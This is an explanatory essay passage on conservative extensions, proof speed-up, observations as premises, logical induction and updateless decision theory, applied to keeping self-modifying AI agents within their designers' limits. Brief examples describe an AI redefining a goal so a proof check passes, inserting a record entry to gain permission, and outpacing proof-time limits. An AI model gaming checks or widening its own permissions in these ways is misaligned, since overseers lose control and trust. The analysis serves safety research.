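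Checking that a proof uses no unapproved axioms doesn't show that an extension is conservative, because an approved axiom may not be conservative. Lean's three standard axioms, for example, together prove that every statement is either true or false, which its basic constructive logic doesn't prove. The check would also flag some conservative axioms as unapproved, such as c = 0 for a new constant c. Finally, it covers only one theorem at a time, whereas conservativity covers every theorem of L that T′ proves.

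The list of axioms doesn't show whether the theorem's meaning has changed. Suppose an AI system has to prove "right → G", and its file defines G as 0 = 0. The definition is conservative and uses no axioms, so it adds nothing to the list, but the theorem has nothing to do with the gate. A reliable checker must therefore compare the statement, and every definition it depends on, with a version that the AI system can't edit.

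With that precaution, an agent could use such a list in place of the acceptance rule. The approved axioms would be exactly those of T, with the proof assistant's built-in rules for definitions counted as part of T. If a proof of "b → G" depends only on approved axioms, T proves "b → G", whatever other axioms the agent has added. The agent could then experiment with any extension and still act only on theorems of T. But it would have to reject a proof that uses a conservative addition, such as the compositional axioms for truth, until a converter had turned it into a proof in T.

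## What the constraint costs an agent that learns

An agent that accepts only conservative extensions can't settle a sentence of L that its original theory leaves open, but it can find shorter proofs of the theorems it already had. Logicians call this speed-up, and measure it by comparing the number of symbols in the shortest proofs of a sentence of L in T and in T′. The speed-up is at most polynomial if there is a polynomial p such that every sentence of L with a proof of n symbols in T′ has a proof of at most p(n) symbols in T. It is superexponential if no bound in the sequence 2^n, 2^(2^n), 2^(2^(2^n)) and so on is large enough.

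### How sets make proofs shorter

ACA0 is a theory of numbers and sets of numbers. For every formula that doesn't quantify over sets, it proves that the numbers satisfying the formula form a set. Its induction axiom applies only to sets. ACA also has induction for formulas that quantify over sets, and it proves Con(PA).

ACA0 is conservative over PA because any model of PA becomes a model of ACA0 if we take the sets to be the collections defined by formulas of L, which may name particular objects in the model. Induction holds for these sets because PA has induction for formulas of L. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZF by adding classes, and a similar argument shows that it is conservative. Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay showed in the 1980s that ACA0 has superexponential speed-up over PA, and GB over ZF.

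The sentences with the large gains state that PA has no short proof of a contradiction. For each number N, one such sentence is "no proof in PA with at most N symbols ends in 0 = 1". PA can prove each of these sentences by checking finitely many proofs. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák proved that for large N, the shortest PA proof of the sentence has at least N^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed number greater than 0.

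ACA0 has short proofs of such sentences for some enormous values of N. A number k is *covered* if some set records which sentences of L with at most k logical symbols are true.

1. 0 is covered. If k is covered, so is k + 1, because the truth of a longer sentence depends on the truth of its parts.
2. ACA0 can't conclude by induction that every number is covered, because "covered" states that a set exists, and its induction applies only to sets.
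3. Call x *strong* if y + 2^x is covered whenever y is. Line 1 shows that 0 is strong. If x is strong, we can add 2^x twice, so x + 1 is strong too. And if x is strong, 2^x is covered, because 0 is.
4. "Strong" holds of 0 and passes from x to x + 1, just as "covered" does, so we can define a third property from it in the same way, and continue. After six rounds, 0 has the last property. So 1 has the property before it, and going back through the others we get 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Finally, 2^65,536 is covered.
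5. Let N be 2^65,536. A single set records the truth of every sentence that can occur in a proof with at most N symbols. By induction on a set defined from it, every line of such a proof is true, so the last line is not 0 = 1.

Each round adds little to the length of the proof if every definition mentions the previous property only once, which is also how we kept R30 short. But 2^65,536 has 19,729 digits and its hundredth root has 198, so if ε were 1/100, the proof in PA would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

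Truth predicates don't always help this much. Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło (2019), in *Truth and Feasible Reducibility*, proved that CT⁻, the compositional axioms without induction for True, has at most polynomial speed-up over PA. Their procedure converts any CT⁻ proof of a sentence of L into a PA proof in time polynomial in the length of the original. Leigh's earlier conversion had only a superexponential bound.

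The result depends on PA having infinitely many axioms. Enayat and colleagues cite a theorem by Martin Fischer that the same truth axioms have superexponential speed-up over any base theory with finitely many axioms. The truth axioms also have this speed-up over PA if we add the sentence "every induction axiom of PA is true", and the extension remains conservative.

Roughly, this sentence lets us prove that if every proof of k lines contains only true lines, so does every proof of k + 1 lines. We can then use the trick with strong numbers to reach enormous values of k without induction for True. CT⁻ alone can prove the axioms of PA true only one at a time, but a finite list of axioms can be combined into a single sentence.

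An agent that converts each proof back into a proof in T before acting can therefore use CT⁻ with moderate overhead. No converter can be practical for every ACA0 proof, because some theorems with manageable proofs in ACA0 have no proof in T short enough to write down.

### Finding the shorter proof

A short proof is useful only if the agent can find it. *Automating Induction by Reflection* (2021) tested a finite conservative extension on programs that search for proofs. Such programs need a finite list of axioms, but PA has a separate induction axiom for each formula. Several programs have special methods for induction, but with the extended axioms, a program without such methods could use induction too.

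The extension adds terms and formulas as new kinds of object, with axioms that define when a formula is true for given values of its variables. Another axiom states induction for all formulas. The extension is conservative over PA because we can expand any model of PA by letting the new objects be the actual formulas of L, with their truth values in that model. The new induction axiom is then true because PA has induction for each formula.

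In a preliminary test that didn't involve induction, the programs had to use the new definition of truth to prove that 11 axioms and 20 simple consequences were true. With ten seconds per problem, one version of the prover Zipperposition solved 28 of the 31, while the prover Vampire solved 15. Other programs solved one of the three that this version missed, but none solved the other two. Vampire may have scored lower because it applied the equations that define the new functions in the wrong direction, so it couldn't simply calculate with them.

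The main test had 23 problems that required induction, such as showing that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. At least one program solved 16 of them with its built-in methods, but only 3 through the finite extension. Z3, which had no built-in support for induction, solved some through the extension. The result shows that programs can perform very differently with two theories that have the same theorems in L. It doesn't rule out a better search strategy, because the ten-second limit was short and the built-in methods were specialised for such problems.

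A conservative extension can change what an agent does by changing which proofs it can find in time. Suppose the agent whose goal is to keep the gate shut can start a program that checks every proof in PA with at most 2^65,536 symbols and opens the gate if one of them ends in 0 = 1. Starting the program is harmless, and PA can prove this, but the proof is too long for the agent to write out. After the agent adopts ACA0, it can find a short proof and start the program. New axioms can also slow the search so much that the agent no longer finds a proof it used to find within the time limit. The acceptance rule doesn't detect either change, so designers who rely on a time limit to prevent certain actions have to reconsider the limit whenever the agent extends its theory.

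### Observations as premises

A delivery robot's camera shows that a door is open at time 5. If T doesn't already imply this, adding it as an axiom would create a new theorem in L, so the acceptance rule forbids it.

New vocabulary doesn't avoid the problem. The robot could introduce a symbol Seen and add either "Seen(5)" or "if Seen(t), then the door is open at t". Each is conservative on its own, the second because Seen might apply to nothing. But together they imply that the door is open at time 5, so once the robot has adopted one, it has to refuse the other.

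A common fix is to keep the observations outside the theory. The robot stores them in a record, and O is the sentence that joins all the entries with "and". The robot then proves "O → φ" in T instead of adding O to T and proving φ. It can reach the same conclusions this way, because T with O added as an axiom proves φ exactly when T proves "O → φ". The licensing rule then permits b when T proves "O → (b → G)".

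Suppose T has the axiom that if the door is open at time t and the robot drives forward at t + 1, it delivers its parcel. Setting t = 5 gives that if the door is open at time 5, driving forward at time 6 delivers the parcel. Once the robot records that the door is open at time 5, it gains permission to drive forward at time 6, even though T hasn't changed.

This repair fits well with the acceptance rule because, if O, b and G are in L, a conservative extension of T adds no permissions when the record stays the same. But any new entry in the record can add permissions, so the designers have to control which entries are allowed. If the agent at the gate could record "pressing the right switch opens the gate", it could press that switch without changing T. A safer design allows only entries such as "camera 2 returned 1 at time 5" and uses T to derive what a reading implies.

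Faulty sensors are then a serious problem. Suppose T implies that the door is open when camera 1 returns 1 and shut when camera 2 returns 0, and both happen at once because one camera is broken. T refutes O, so it proves "O → (b → G)" for every action b, and the robot may do anything. We can avoid this by changing the axioms to "if camera 1 is working and returns 1, the door is open", and similarly for camera 2. Conflicting readings then imply only that at least one camera is broken. But the robot can now prove that the door is open only if it has the premise that a camera is working, and that camera's readings can't establish that premise.

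Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic licensing rule doesn't include sensor readings. If we add a record of them to the rule, the difficulty with successors remains. A parent has to approve its successor before it knows what the successor will observe, so it would need to prove that for every possible record O, if O is true and T proves "O → (b → G)", then b leads to G. When the record is empty, this is the same trust in T's proofs that Löb's theorem rules out. The parent would also need a reason to think that the successor's records will be true.

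### Laws that go beyond the record

Suppose the robot has seen the door open at times 5, 15, 25 and 35. A person would probably expect it to be open at time 45 and at every later time that ends in 5. The robot can't prove this from its record if T has a model in which the door is open at those four times and shut at time 45. Storing observations as premises therefore doesn't let the robot generalise. In that case, "If O, then the door is open at every time that ends in 5" is a sentence of L that T doesn't prove, so no conservative extension of T proves it either.

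The robot could add the law itself to the record, but it would be treating a guess as an observation. If the door stayed shut at time 45, the record would contradict itself and permit every action.

T can support some learning if the designers put enough possibilities into it. Suppose T has the axiom that the door opens every k steps, for some fixed k that the axiom doesn't specify. After the robot has watched the door through one complete cycle, it knows that k is 10, and T proves "if O, then the door opens every 10 steps". The robot has learned a general law without any change to T. However, the axiom already contained the assumption that the door opens at a fixed interval. If the door follows an irregular timetable, O will eventually contradict T.

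The acceptance rule therefore lets an agent find out which of the possibilities in its theory is actual, but not generalise in a way the theory doesn't already provide for. Some of the excluded additions are true and useful, as with the reflection axioms for a sound theory.

### Can a theory do without its theoretical terms?

Scientific theories often explain observations by means of things no one can observe directly, such as electrons. In a 1958 essay, the philosopher Carl Hempel set out an argument that the terms for such things are unnecessary, which he called the theoretician's dilemma:

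1. If theoretical terms do not help to connect observations with one another, a theory doesn't need them.
2. If they do help, the theory implies certain connections between observations.
3. We can state those connections directly, without the theoretical terms.
4. So theoretical terms are unnecessary either way.

Let L be a language that describes only what we can observe, T a theory in L, and T′ an extension of T that adds theoretical terms. If T′ is conservative over T, the new terms add no theorems in L. If it is not, we can add its new theorems in L to T as axioms and drop the terms.

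William Craig had shown in 1953 that such axioms always exist in a mechanically recognisable form. A program can list all the theorems of T′ that are sentences of L, as φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on. But a sentence that hasn't appeared yet may still appear later, so the program can't always tell when a sentence is not on the list. Craig replaced each φn with n copies of φn joined by "and". To check whether a sentence of m symbols is one of these new axioms, the program lists the first m theorems and checks whether the sentence consists of n copies of φn for some n up to m. It can stop there because any later axiom has more than m symbols. The new axioms imply exactly the same sentences of L as T′.

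For an agent, this doesn't make T′ safer. The new theory is conservative over T only if T′ is, so the acceptance rule either accepts both or rejects both. The agent also has to keep searching for proofs in T′ to list the new theory's axioms. There are infinitely many of them, and they lack the structure that makes a scientific theory usable. Hempel objected that such a theory would be unmanageable.

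Hempel's other objection matters more for an agent that learns. Suppose we add the term "white phosphorus" to L, with axioms stating that all white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and ignites at about 30 °C. This extension is conservative, because the axioms would also be true if there were no white phosphorus. So Craig's method yields no new observational axioms. But someone who finds a substance with the first three properties may reasonably guess that it is white phosphorus and keep it away from heat. The theoretical term lets them predict the fourth property from the first three, although the axioms don't prove the prediction.

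The acceptance rule would let an agent add these axioms. If the agent draws only conclusions it can prove, it learns nothing new in L. If it also makes reasonable guesses, it may reach new conclusions in L, and conservativity does not limit them.

In 1965, Hilary Putnam rejected the assumption that prediction is the only purpose of science. People also want to know about viruses and radio stars for their own sake. An agent's goal may also concern such things. If the goal is to remove a virus, G contains the word "virus", and a theory without that word can't express the goal.

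### Mathematics as a conservative extension

In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), the philosopher Hartry Field used conservativity to explain how mathematics could be useful even if numbers do not exist. Suppose a physical theory doesn't mention numbers, and we add mathematics to derive a conclusion that doesn't mention them either. Field claimed that the conclusion already followed from the physical theory, so mathematics only makes the reasoning shorter. To support this, Field restated Newton's theory of gravity using relations between points of space-time instead of numbers.

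Counting gives a simple example. If there are exactly two cables on the left and three on the right, and none on both sides, there are exactly five cables. Logic alone can prove this, because "there are at least two cables" can be written without numbers as "there are cables x and y, and x is not y". With 2,000 cables on one side and 3,000 on the other, arithmetic still gives the total in one line. We could still avoid numbers, but the usual formula for "there are at least 5,000 cables" needs 12,497,500 clauses to state that all the cables differ from one another.

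If Field is right, an agent whose language L describes only switches and cables could adopt much of mathematics under the acceptance rule. This would not apply to the agents discussed so far, whose language includes arithmetic.

Stewart Shapiro replied in 1983 that Field's own theory of space-time can describe arithmetic, because a row of equally spaced points can stand for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. By Gödel's theorem, the theory can't prove a statement about points that expresses its own consistency. If we add set theory and allow sets of points, we can prove that statement, so the extension is not conservative. Field can answer that the statement was already true in every intended model of the theory. That is enough to defend a view about logical consequence, but not for an agent whose permissions depend on what it can prove.

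### Beliefs that the agent can revise

Another way to learn is to leave T unchanged and assign probabilities to the sentences that T doesn't settle. The robot can then become more confident that the door will be open at time 45 without adding an axiom. If the door stays shut, the robot lowers the probability of the general law to 0. If the robot had added the law as an axiom, the acceptance rule would have prevented it from removing it.

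Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. A standard argument for the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument tacitly assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the agent. It is unclear what "exactly as much" means when the agent hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, because some facts are only harder to infer than others.

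Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires only that the agent be hard to exploit. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs buy and sell sentences. A true sentence pays 1, and a false one pays 0. The prices satisfy the requirement if no trading program that runs in a reasonable amount of time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, if a program can detect a pattern in the theorems of T before anyone has proved them, the prices have to reflect that pattern, because otherwise the program could profit from it.

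In the limit, a logical inductor over T assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T, 0 to every sentence that T refutes, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 to every sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. A logical inductor that starts from PA therefore gives some probability to Con(PA) and some to ¬Con(PA), and it doesn't have to adopt either as an axiom. We can include observations by adding them to the list of settled sentences.

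The acceptance rule does not limit such beliefs, since their probabilities can change while the theorems of T stay the same. We could instead require an extension to leave the probability of every sentence of L unchanged. But that would exclude a useful new concept such as white phosphorus whenever it improved the agent's predictions, which was the original problem. An agent that acts on probabilities therefore needs some other guarantee that it will keep the properties its designers wanted.

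### Agents that have no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to change how it makes decisions. They study updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows UDT evaluates each choice using its initial beliefs and considers what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

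In the standard example, Omega, a being who predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100, but only to someone who would have paid the $10 after heads. Paying after heads looks like a pure loss, but before the flip a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. Most other agents would want to bind themselves in advance, which is a form of self-modification.

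In the formal model, a policy assigns an action to each possible observation. A self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. Each such action has a harmless imitation that looks the same from the outside. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its circuits.

One version of UDT chooses a whole policy at once. If the environment is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects utility, then any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it and is equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could choose its response to every situation in one calculation.

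Another version of UDT chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now. Such an agent may have a reason to modify itself, so a theorem has to exclude these cases.

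The main theorem concerns self-modifications that change only one response. Suppose that tonight the delivery robot can solder its circuits so that tomorrow, if it sees an open door, it will drive through. The argument that it has no reason to do so runs as follows:

1. By a fairness assumption, soldering has the same expected utility as pretending to solder, given that the robot will drive through the door tomorrow anyway.
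2. That is at most the expected utility of the best harmless action tonight together with the best response tomorrow.
3. By a further assumption, the robot expects at least as much if it learns only that tomorrow's response will be the best one, without learning which response that is.
4. The theorem assumes that there are no coordination problems, so tomorrow's best response is also the one that the robot's own decision procedure will choose.
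5. The robot already knows that it will follow this procedure, so learning it makes no difference. Soldering is therefore no better than the best harmless action tonight.

This argument respects the Vingean Principle because the robot doesn't need to predict what it will do tomorrow. But the third step requires the robot to know or overestimate the value of tomorrow's choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good a chess move will be before knowing what it is, and admit that it almost violates the principle. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, and they haven't yet given a realistic account of how it could do so.

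The conclusion is modest because an agent with no strict preference for self-modification may still modify itself when doing so is exactly as good as not doing so. A guarantee that the agent keeps its decision procedure also doesn't ensure that its beliefs are accurate or its goal is good.

Combining these results with logical induction is harder still. UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, but a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost arbitrary because it has had no time to think. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it learns later whenever that would be better. Their example is a version of Omega's game in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice flips. If, after tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done given those same flips, the agent should estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below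 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice flips and pay.

It is also unclear what counts as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. The natural choice is its whole state of belief, but a sentence listing all its current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it assigns a probability. Sam Eisenstat's modified form of logical induction deals with this problem, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that it will lead to a more realistic theorem, with some further conditions.

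An online manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to replace the assumption in the third step with an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns, though it needs other assumptions. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project that uses two logical inductors to study when one should trust the other. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI.
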